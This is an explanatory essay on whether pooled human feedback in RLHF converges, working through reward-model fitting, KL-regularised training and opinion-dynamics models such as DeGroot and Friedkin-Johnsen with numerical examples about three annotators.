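# Whether aggregated human feedback for AI training converges to a stable consensus

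## How human feedback is pooled, and what could converge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits behaviour that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. People called annotators compare the model's outputs. Developers fit a scoring function to those comparisons, then train the model to score well. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of the training that begins once a model has learned to predict text.

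Annotators often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. Those who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, yet each response still got a single score. The process therefore turns disagreement into one target, meaning the behaviour that training aims at once the feedback has been combined. Older theory describes how people who keep averaging their views with other people's can end up agreeing. Whether it applies to the question of whether this target settles depends on what is supposed to be converging.

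### From comparisons to a trained model

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, which could continue text but did not reliably answer questions, and trained it to imitate contractors' responses to about 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting policy, called the reference policy, and penalises the model for moving away from it.

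For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step at this point. Where several annotators have judged the same output, designers combine the judgments, for instance by majority vote. The early projects usually had only one label per comparison, so there was nothing to combine. Ouyang and colleagues collected a single label for most comparisons to save money. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, also collected one label for most pairs. With one label per pair, the pooling happens in the next step, when designers fit a single scoring function to everybody's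 labels at once.

That function is the reward model. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

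The formula doesn't identify the annotator. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. If the disagreements reflect real differences in values, the formula is instead combining preferences by a rule that nobody has explicitly chosen.

The last step trains the policy against the reward model. Written as a formula, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

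$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's responses, over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The second is the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they match; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy; and $\beta$, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. (Conventions differ, and Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse.) For a fixed reward model the best policy has an exact form:

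$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a 50% probability, and annotators prefer the first 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. At a temperature of 1, the trained model gives the first response 70% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 84% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9%. So the temperature determines how much of a split among annotators remains in the model's responses.

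### Consensus, aggregate and settled disagreement

Four friends renting a holiday cottage have to decide what to spend per night. Their positions are 60, 80, 100 and 180 pounds. The mean is 105, which none of them holds. It is an aggregate, meaning a single result computed from many positions, whether or not anyone holds it. The median, 90, is another aggregate, and the four positions alone give no reason to prefer either one.

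Now suppose they talk it over and all four come to think 90 is right. They have reached a consensus, a state in which every member holds the same position. The mean and the median are now both 90, so the choice between them no longer matters.

Alternatively, the friends may end the evening at 70, 80, 100 and 150, with further talk changing nobody's position. This is settled disagreement, in which positions have stopped changing but still differ. The friends can book at 100, the new mean, and have a good holiday, but neither the booking nor the end of the argument means that they agree.

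Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator's label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, while the most common label among three annotators matched it 77% of the time. Pooling labels raised agreement with the researchers without requiring any annotator to change their mind.

### Four things that might converge

"Convergence" in RLHF could refer to the fitted estimate as labels accumulate, the annotators' positions as they revise them, the policy during training, or the target over successive rounds of feedback and release. One of these can converge without the others, but people easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

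The estimate has the strongest mathematical support. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant, which is unavoidable because only the gaps between scores matter. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the total squared error in the fitted reward gaps, summed over all comparisons. The bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so the average error per comparison must shrink as comparisons accumulate. Both results assume that a true score exists and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Where annotators differ, there may be no such score. Halpern and colleagues show that the fit can still approach a definite limit as comparisons accumulate, though what that limit represents about the pooled labels is a separate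 question.

A pooled score can converge even if the annotators never agree. Suppose 700 of 1,000 annotators always prefer response A to response B, the other 300 always prefer B, and each label comes from an annotator picked at random. After 100 labels, the estimated reward gap between A and B is around 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22. After 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.02, but the annotators' preferences haven't changed, and two annotators picked at random still agree 58% of the time. The pooled score also doesn't describe any individual annotator, because a fit to the labels of one who always chooses A would push the gap towards infinity.

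If all thousand annotators had talked and come to prefer A, their positions would have converged, but the maximum-likelihood estimate would not converge to a finite value. Every label would favour A, and a larger gap between the two responses' scores would always make those labels slightly more probable. In practice, developers prevent this by limiting the scores or stopping the fitting early. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward because a similar difficulty arises when one response is almost certain to be preferred.

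Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, fitted reward models to the labels of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they were fitted to. So the score learned from pooled labels depended only modestly on which annotators were in the pool, even though annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The researchers had screened these annotators, partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, so a broader pool might well give a less stable score.

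There is little evidence on whether annotators' own positions converge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. Discussion may reduce such disagreement. The annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' project had a shared chat room where they discussed difficult comparisons. Among the researchers, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on those they had discussed. These rates suggest that discussion helps, but they come from different sets of comparisons, so they don't measure its effect. The project also gave annotators regular feedback on their performance and dismissed the weakest. Agreement can therefore rise because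 annotators learn what their employer wants or because dissenters leave, without a group of equals averaging its views.

Annotators' positions can also move without any contact between them. Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria annotators use, by putting the same kind of comparison into most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, but individual ratings are less steady. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models. In about 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say what it would mean for that annotator's position to converge,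 and a study of mutual influence that ignored this inconsistency could mistake it for people changing each other's minds.

It is also unclear whether annotators should converge. Coyne argues that this depends on their role. If they stand in for the designers, disagreement is error and agreement is a reasonable check on quality. If they represent a population with varied views, their disagreement is part of what the designers set out to measure, and training it away would spoil the measurement.

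Under the exact form given earlier, a fixed reward model, reference policy and temperature determine a single best policy, which actual training only approximates. Even a statistically sound reward estimate doesn't guarantee that this policy is good. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the maximum-likelihood fit converges, but a policy trained on it can still perform badly. Training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, including those that score high only because few comparisons included them. A "pessimistic" fit, which lowers scores where data are sparse, gives better policies, provided the comparisons cover the kinds of responses a good policy would give.

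The last thing that could converge is the target itself, over successive rounds of training. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the newest policy, fitting a new reward model and training again indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues alternated large batches of labelling with retraining on everything collected so far. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training. Each new policy changes the responses that annotators see, so the fitted scores can shift even if every annotator's taste is fixed. Tastes may also change after people have spent a year using the previous release.

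### Where models of opinion averaging apply

In the DeGroot model, the best-known averaging model, each person repeatedly replaces their position with a weighted average of the group's positions. This directly describes annotators who revise their views in light of one another's. It does not describe how an estimate becomes more precise as labels accumulate, because existing labels do not change, or how a policy trains against a fixed reward model. The model applies to the policy or the target only where people or models see one another's positions and revise their own.

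In some settings, preferences are reconciled through repeated updating. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, distinguishes these from ordinary RLHF, which reconciles preferences once, before the policy is optimised. His examples are federated training, in which institutions train together without pooling their raw data, and deployments where models with different objectives see one another's outputs. In his mathematical model, each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy towards what its own preference data favour, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The model uses a form of averaging related to DeGroot's, applied to the logarithms of probabilities.

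Whether agents reach consensus depends on a design choice that looks minor, namely whether other agents' policies shape an agent's reference policy or its standard of comparison. In one worked example, three agents judge responses by a fixed outside standard, and each agent's reference policy is an average of the policies it observes. All three end up concentrated on the same response. In a second version with the same agents and preferences, each agent has its own fixed reference policy, and the others' current policies supply only the standard of comparison. The three then settle on different policies and stay there.

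## Repeated weighted averaging and where it leads

Vojnović's agents average the logarithms of their probabilities. Older models average the positions themselves, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose three annotators, Anna, Ben and Carol, rate how acceptable it is for a chatbot to answer a complaint bluntly, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Anna starts at 0.9, and Ben and Carol at 0.3. Each looks at the others' ratings and revises their own, repeating this until no rating changes.

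Anna, Ben and Carol can reach a consensus that lies outside the range between the median (0.3) and the mean (0.5) of their starting positions. If Ben and Carol give Anna's opinion more weight than she gives theirs, all three can end up at 0.70. With other weights, they can end up at 0.3 or never agree. These weights are hard to infer from the ratings alone.

### The DeGroot model

The averaging rule that DeGroot (1974) proposed has everyone revise at once:

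$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad x(t+1) = W x(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the position of person $i$ after $t$ rounds, and $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each row of the matrix $W$ holds one person's attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. For Anna, Ben and Carol, in that order, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

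Anna gives 80% of the weight to her own position and 10% to each of the others. Ben and Carol each give 40% to Anna's position and 60% to their own, and ignore each other's. After one round, Anna is at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.78, and Ben and Carol are both at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

| Round | Anna | Ben and Carol | Gap | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
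| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.006 | 0.698 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |

Keeping the weights fixed throughout is a strong assumption. Ben doesn't notice that Anna's new rating already includes some of his own old one. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that the first round can be quite sensible. If people's errors follow a normal distribution, a careful statistician would also take a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. People are naive in the later rounds, when they keep using the same weights as if each round brought new information.

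The idea is older than DeGroot's paper. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), the social psychologist John French introduced a special case in 1956, in which people give equal weight to every position they can see, including their own. French mainly wanted to measure social power. He stated conditions for consensus without proof, and Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. DeGroot came to the problem from statistics. In his model, experts each hold a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and want to agree on a joint one. Earlier work had defined the joint distribution as the equilibrium of a betting game modelled on horse racing. Averaging was an easier substitute because finding that equilibrium takes some optimisation.

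A position can therefore be a single number or a list of numbers. If each annotator assigns probabilities to five possible replies, the probability of each reply follows the same equation, and each annotator's five probabilities still sum to one after every round.

Averaging never takes anyone outside the range of the starting positions, because a weighted average without negative weights lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. Anna, Ben and Carol will stay between 0.3 and 0.9 whatever their attention weights are, even if the weights change every round. If three people start at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, talk, and all end up at 0.9, no attention weights can explain the result. Experiments on real groups can look for shifts like this.

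### When the group reaches consensus

Noorazar (2020), in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, credits Berger with showing that a group reaches consensus from every possible start if and only if some power of $W$ has a column in which every entry is positive. Since $x(t) = W^t x(0)$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W^t$ is the weight of person $j$'s starting position in person $i$'s position after $t$ rounds. If every entry in column $j$ is positive, person $j$'s starting position influences everyone's position at that round.

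It is easy to see why this is enough. Suppose that everyone's position after $t$ rounds gives a share of at least $c$ to Anna's starting position. Then all the positions have that much in common, and the gap between the highest and the lowest is at most $1-c$ times what it was. Another $t$ rounds shrink it by at least the same factor, and so on towards zero. The condition is also necessary. If every start leads to consensus, everyone's weights on the starting positions must converge to the same list. At least one entry in that list is positive, so the matching column eventually has no zeros. In the example $W$ already has such a column, because its first column is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). So $c$ is 0.4, and the gap must shrink by at least 40% a round. (With these starting positions it shrinks by 60%.)

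*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* also gives the condition in terms of who listens to whom, which is often easier to check. If everybody gives some weight to their own position, positions always settle. They settle on a consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one person's position can reach everyone else through a chain of listeners. Any nonzero weight is enough, even one per cent, though the process may then take a very long time.

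A split group fails the test. Suppose Anna listens only to herself, while Ben and Carol listen only to themselves and each other. Anna stays at 0.9 and the other two stay at 0.3. In larger groups, each closed circle, whose members listen only to people within it, reaches its own consensus. Golub and Jackson show that people outside the circles end up at weighted averages of the circles' consensus values. A fourth annotator who gave equal weight to Anna, Ben and herself would end at 0.6 wherever she started.

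In the other failure, positions cycle forever instead of settling. Suppose Anna gives half her attention to Ben, half to Carol and none to herself, while Ben and Carol give all of theirs to Anna. After one round Anna is at 0.3 and the other two are at 0.9. After two rounds they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Mathematicians call such a network periodic. Anna's starting position reaches everyone, but never in the same round. In a group where each person's position can reach all the others, the cycling dies out if even one person gives any weight to their own current view. Few people discard their own view entirely every time they hear another, so this failure is more likely in a badly designed simulation than in a real meeting.

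### Whose starting position counts

When averaging does lead to consensus, the consensus is a weighted mean of the starting positions:

$$x^* = \sum_i s_i\, x_i(0)$$

The weight $s_i$ is person $i$'s influence, and the influences sum to one. They depend only on $W$. To find them, imagine that the discussion had begun one round later, from the positions in $x(1)$. It would end in the same place, so the influences must give the same total whether they multiply $x(0)$ or $Wx(0)$. This has to hold for any starting positions, so

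$$s_i = \sum_j s_j\, w_{ji}$$

Here $s$ is a left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1. This means a person's influence is the total attention they receive, weighted by each listener's own influence. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank web pages by the links they receive.

For Anna, the equation is $s_A = 0.8 s_A + 0.4 s_B + 0.4 s_C$. Rearranging it shows that her influence is twice Ben's and Carol's combined, so the three influences are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The consensus is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.70.

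Anna has four times Ben's influence because she moves more slowly, even though Ben gives more attention to himself than to her. Each round she covers a fifth of the distance to the other two, while they cover two-fifths of the distance to her. They therefore move twice as far as she does before all three meet (0.4 compared with 0.2).

People have equal influence, and the consensus equals the mean, only when every column of $W$ sums to one as well as every row. If all $n$ people have influence $1/n$, the equation becomes $1/n = (1/n)\sum_j w_{ji}$, which is true exactly when column $i$ sums to one. This means everyone must receive one unit of attention, the same amount they give. In the example, Anna's column sums to 1.6, and Ben's and Carol's sum to 0.7 each. If Ben and Carol cut the attention they give Anna from 40% to 10% and kept the rest for themselves, every column would sum to one,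 and the consensus would be 0.5.

Reynolds and Tudisco (2023), in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*, show for a continuous-time version of the model that symmetric weights keep the mean constant. Symmetry, where any two people give each other the same attention, is stricter than the column condition. For example, three people sitting in a ring could each give half their attention to themselves and half to the person on their left. Every column would sum to one even though no pair would be symmetric.

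Column sums show whether influence is equal, but not how much each person has. Anna's column sum of 1.6, divided by three, gives 0.53, the weight of her starting position in the group's mean after one round. Her eventual influence is higher because Ben and Carol keep listening to her, and because the positions she hears from them already contain hers.

Even when people give equal weight to everyone they hear, some can have more influence than others. Suppose Anna can see all three ratings, while Ben and Carol can each see only Anna's and their own, and everyone weights the ratings they see equally. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* works out this case as an example of French's model. Anna has an influence of 3/7 and Ben and Carol have 2/7 each, which would put their consensus at about 0.56. Golub and Jackson explain that when listening is mutual and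 people weight their contacts equally, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. An annotator who talks to everybody in the office can therefore shift the consensus even if nobody has decided to defer to them.

### How long agreement takes

Most discussions stop after a few rounds, so how fast positions converge matters as well as where they converge. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which a round of averaging multiplies some pattern of positions by $\lambda$. A consensus is such a pattern with $\lambda = 1$, because averaging leaves it unchanged. The other patterns are forms of disagreement. After $t$ rounds a fraction $\lambda^t of each one is left, so the one whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value lasts longest.

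In the example the eigenvalues are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.4 applies to the disagreement between Anna and the other two, so the gap in the table shrinks to 40% of its previous size every round. The 0.6 applies to disagreement between Ben and Carol, who ignore each other, but it has no effect here because they start at the same rating. If Ben had started at 0.4 and Carol at 0.2, the consensus would still be 0.70, but the gap between them would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12 to 0.072, more slowly than their shared disagreement with Anna.

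According to Golub and Jackson, the time to agreement is roughly proportional to $-1/\log|\lambda_2|$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue in magnitude. This expression is about 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.6 and about 100 for 0.99, so agreement takes about fifty times as many rounds in the second case. Eigenvalues close to one occur when a group divides into subgroups whose members listen mostly to one another. Two subgroups with a weak link between them will eventually agree, but for a long time they will look like a group that has split. In a group that really has split, and in a periodic one, the second eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly one, so some of the disagreement never shrinks.

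### Three ways to lose the consensus at 0.70

Agreement comes so easily in averaging models that it bothered some of the people who worked on them. Robert Abelson, who proposed a continuous-time version in 1964, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that stays divided. Friedkin and Johnsen answered by letting people hold on to their starting positions. Their model adds one term to DeGroot's:

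$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + \theta_i\, x_i(0)$$

The number $\theta_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly person $i$ holds to their initial opinion. At 0 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at 1 they never change their opinion. Reynolds and Tudisco describe this as each person minimising a penalty that rises with the square of their distance from other people's opinions and from their own initial opinion.

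Suppose all three annotators have a tie of one half. After the first round they are at 0.84, 0.42 and 0.42, and they eventually settle at 0.825, 0.45 and 0.45, where another round changes nothing. Plain averaging would take Anna from 0.825 to 0.75, and halfway between 0.75 and her original 0.9 is 0.825 again. For Ben, averaging gives 0.60, and halfway between that and his original 0.3 is 0.45. The gap has narrowed from 0.6 to 0.375 and won't narrow further, so a developer who wants one number still has to choose an aggregate, such as the mean (0.575) or the median (0.45).

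Weaker ties leave less disagreement. With ties of one-tenth, Anna ends at about 0.73 and the others at about 0.64. But consensus is impossible if even two people have different starting positions and keep any tie to them. At a consensus, averaging would change nothing, so the ties would pull away anyone who had started elsewhere, which must include at least one of the two. DeGroot's result therefore depends on people keeping essentially no attachment to their initial views, which is a strong assumption when those views concern their values.

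The outcome also depends on which position people are attached to. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, review a version in which a group holds a series of discussions and people are tied to the position they held at the start of the latest one. With ties of one half, the annotators would end their second discussion at about 0.78, 0.54 and 0.54, and over many discussions they would approach 0.70 after all. When ties differ, people with stronger ties gain influence. If Ben's tie were 0.9 while the others' stayed at one half, his long-run influence would rise from 1/6 to 9/14, and the eventual consensus would be about 0.47.

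If Ben never moves under plain averaging, his row of $W$ becomes (0, 1, 0) and everyone ends at 0.3, even though Anna gives him only 10% of her weight and Carol gives him none. Every round mixes a little more of his 0.3 into Anna's position, and some of that reaches Carol through Anna, while Ben's position stays fixed. His influence becomes 1, and Anna's falls from 2/3 to zero.

This takes much longer than reaching 0.70 did. After three rounds Anna and Carol are both at about 0.66, and an observer could conclude that they had compromised and Ben was the outlier. After ten rounds they are still at about 0.50 and 0.54. They need about fifty rounds to come within 0.01 of Ben, whereas in the original example all three were within 0.01 of one another after five. The long-run limit is therefore a poor predictor of where opinions will stand after a short discussion with a stubborn member.

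If Anna also refuses to move, consensus is impossible because the two fixed positions differ. Carol, who listens only to Anna and herself, moves from 0.3 to 0.9. She ends up disagreeing with the colleague who originally shared her view, even though he never changed his.

Hegselmann and Krause made a different change, to whom people listen to. In their model, as Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019), in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, set it out, people give equal weight to every position within some distance $r$ of their own and ignore the rest:

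$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad N_i(t) = \{\, j : |x_i(t) - x_j(t)| \le r \,\}$$

Here $N_i(t)$ is the set of people person $i$ listens to at round $t$, including themselves, and $|N_i(t)|$ is its size. If $r$ is 0.4, or even 0.59, Anna at 0.9 listens to nobody else. Ben and Carol listen to each other, but they already agree, so nobody moves. At 0.6 everyone listens to everyone, and all three move to the mean of 0.5 in one round. A tiny change in tolerance can therefore change the outcome from no movement to complete agreement, whereas weakening the ties in the Friedkin-Johnsen model closes the gap gradually.

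Adding one person can also produce consensus. If $r$ stays at 0.4 and a fourth annotator, Dev, joins at 0.6, Anna now listens to Dev, Ben and Carol listen to Dev and each other, and Dev listens to everybody. After one round Anna is at 0.75, Dev at 0.525, and Ben and Carol at 0.4. All four are now within 0.4 of one another, and the next round brings them to a consensus at about 0.52. Among annotators who behave this way, agreement could depend on whether the pool happens to include someone in the middle.

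Because the weights in this model depend on the positions, $W$ changes as the discussion goes on, and the test for a fixed $W$ is no longer enough. When *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) appeared, researchers had found only sufficient conditions for convergence under general time-varying weights. Noorazar reports that simulations of a related model, in which people meet in pairs, end with about $1/(2r)$ separate groups on a scale from 0 to 1, and that consensus becomes typical once $r$ exceeds about 0.5. Mixing tolerant and intolerant people can produce consensus even when the tolerant people's $r$ is well below 0.5.

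This makes it difficult to infer causes from the results. Suppose a developer finds that three annotators' ratings were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 both before and after a discussion. The annotators may have ignored views too far from their own, been fully attached to their starting positions, belonged to separate groups, or never opened the discussion chat.

### When averaging finds a true value

If the three ratings are matters of taste, there is no reason so far to consider a final value of 0.70 better or worse than 0.5. Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Carol are estimating what proportion of a chatbot's factual claims are correct. This has a right answer, so we can ask whether averaging brings their estimates closer to it.

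Golub and Jackson study this case. They assume a true value $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Each person starts with an estimate equal to $\mu$ plus an error. The errors are independent and have mean zero, and nobody's estimate is arbitrarily precise. They call a society "wise" if, as it grows, the probability that its consensus lies close to $\mu$ approaches one, however strictly one defines "close". They prove that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as it grows.

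The main step is a short calculation. The consensus is an influence-weighted mean of the estimates, so its expected value is $\mu$ and its variance is $\sum_i s_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of person $i$'s error. If no error has a variance above some bound $V$, then

$$\sum_i s_i^2 \sigma_i^2 \;\le\; V \sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; V\, s_{\max}$$

because the influences sum to one. When the largest influence $s_{\max}$ goes to zero, the variance of the consensus goes with it. But if one person keeps a fixed share of influence as the group grows, their personal error keeps the same share of the consensus, and the other people's independent errors can't be relied on to cancel it.

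With influences of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and equally reliable people, the variance of the consensus is half that of a single estimate, the same as for the mean of two people. The simple mean of all three would have a third of the variance of a single estimate. Making the group bigger hardly helps, as one of Golub and Jackson's examples shows. It has one person at the centre and everyone else around the edge, and with suitable weights it is the annotators' network with more people. Anna still puts 80% of her weight on her own estimate and spreads the other 20% over everyone else, and each of them still puts 40% on hers. Her influence stays at 2/3 however many others there are. With two thousand others, the consensus is about as accurate as the mean of two and a quarter people, while the simple mean would be almost exactly right.

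The problem is the imbalance in attention, and the amount of attention hardly matters. If each person at the edge gave Anna only 0.4% of their attention and she gave away only 0.2% of hers, her influence would still be 2/3. Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom: small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, and they must not confine their own attention to a narrow circle.

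Fast agreement does not imply accuracy. If everyone adopts Anna's estimate, they agree after one round but share her error. A group whose members each keep 99% of the weight on their own estimate and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the whole group needs about 400 rounds to reduce a gap of 0.6 to 0.01, but it ends up at the simple mean.

Unequal influence can also make the consensus more accurate. Razaq and Altafini show that the consensus is most accurate when each person's influence is inversely proportional to the variance of their error. Influences of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are therefore ideal if Anna's error has a quarter of the variance of Ben's or Carol's, and they are more accurate than the simple mean as long as hers has less than half. Whether 0.70 is a better estimate than 0.5 therefore depends on how accurate Anna is compared with Ben and Carol, and neither $W$ nor the ratings contain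 that information.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions about starting positions. If all three annotators had relied on the same faulty reference book, the shared part of their error would pass into the consensus in full, because the influences sum to one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) relaxes the assumption that everybody starts with some information. When only a few people do, some networks that would be wise by Golub and Jackson's test produce a "belief dictatorship", in which the outcome reflects a single person's information.

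People also lose information when they pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two learners trying to predict a number that is the sum of two clues. The first learner sees a clue that is useless on its own, so her best prediction is a constant, and she passes on only that. The second learner sees this constant and the other clue. The second learner's average squared error is at least half of what it would be with no clues, although anyone with both clues could work out the answer exactly. The first clue is lost even though the learners fit their own regressions, which is more flexible than averaging with fixed weights. Annotators who see one another's scores without the reasons for them face much the same difficulty.

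### Why the theorem does not extend to preferences

Golub and Jackson's theorem applies only if every starting position is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. If Anna likes blunt replies and Ben dislikes them, their starting positions of 0.9 and 0.3 reflect different preferences, not noisy measurements of one true acceptability. DeGroot's equation may still describe how the annotators change one another's minds, and Golub and Jackson point out that it can also describe behaviour that people adjust to fit in. But the theorem connects low individual influence with an accurate consensus, and a preference has no true value against which to judge accuracy. Some philosophers argue that people who respect one another's judgment ought to average their views anyway, but their argument concerns the authority of a consensus and doesn't rely on this theorem.

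A defender could take $\mu$ to be the average preference of the whole population. If developers recruit annotators at random, each annotator's position has the population mean as its expected value, and the differences between annotators behave like independent errors. The theorem then applies, and a large group of annotators who average their views will end up close to the population mean, as long as no annotator keeps much influence.

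This is correct, but an opinion poll gives the same guarantee, and a developer could get it at least as reliably by taking the simple mean of the original ratings without any discussion. The guarantee also holds only for the mean. Averaging leads to a mean because every step takes a mean, and that gives a developer no reason to target the mean rather than the median.

Someone who believes that questions of acceptability have right answers can apply the theorem in its original form, but would have to show that people's errors about those answers are independent and centred on the truth. Such errors seem unlikely among annotators who grew up in the same culture, and even less likely if the same employer has screened them for agreement with its own staff.

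## Whether real groups settle where the models predict

Averaging models predict that a group's positions will converge, and they also predict how fast and to what value. With the attention weights in the main example, Anna, Ben and Carol should close 60% of the gap each round and finish at 0.70. A group can match one of these predictions but not another. If all three looked up the answer in the same book, their positions would converge without any averaging.

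Experiments give the models mixed support. People's estimates of facts move towards one another, and the shape of the network affects how accurate the group becomes. Views on contested questions move much less. Groups of language models agree readily, and in one large set of experiments they did so at the predicted speed, but their starting positions often don't explain where they end up.

The most demanding test of these models is whether they can predict where a group will settle. Almost any model of social influence predicts that positions will converge, but predicting where requires knowing the attention weights, which nobody can observe. Experimenters can partly determine these weights by controlling who sees whose answers.

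### Groups estimating facts

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reviews earlier evidence that people's estimates become more similar once they can see one another's, and tests how this affects accuracy. In the online experiment, people estimated quantities such as calorie content. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition, gave each person in a network a random place in it, and compared answers before and after social influence. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones, according to *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, a short summary from Northwestern University.

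Golub and Jackson's theorem would lead one to expect the harm from centralisation, because a central person's error keeps a large share of the consensus. The improvement in decentralised networks is harder to explain. If everyone has equal influence, averaging leaves the group's mean exactly where it was. The mean can improve only if influence is unequal in a helpful way, for instance because people with better estimates hold on to them more firmly. (The median can improve without this, by moving towards a mean that was already closer to the truth.)

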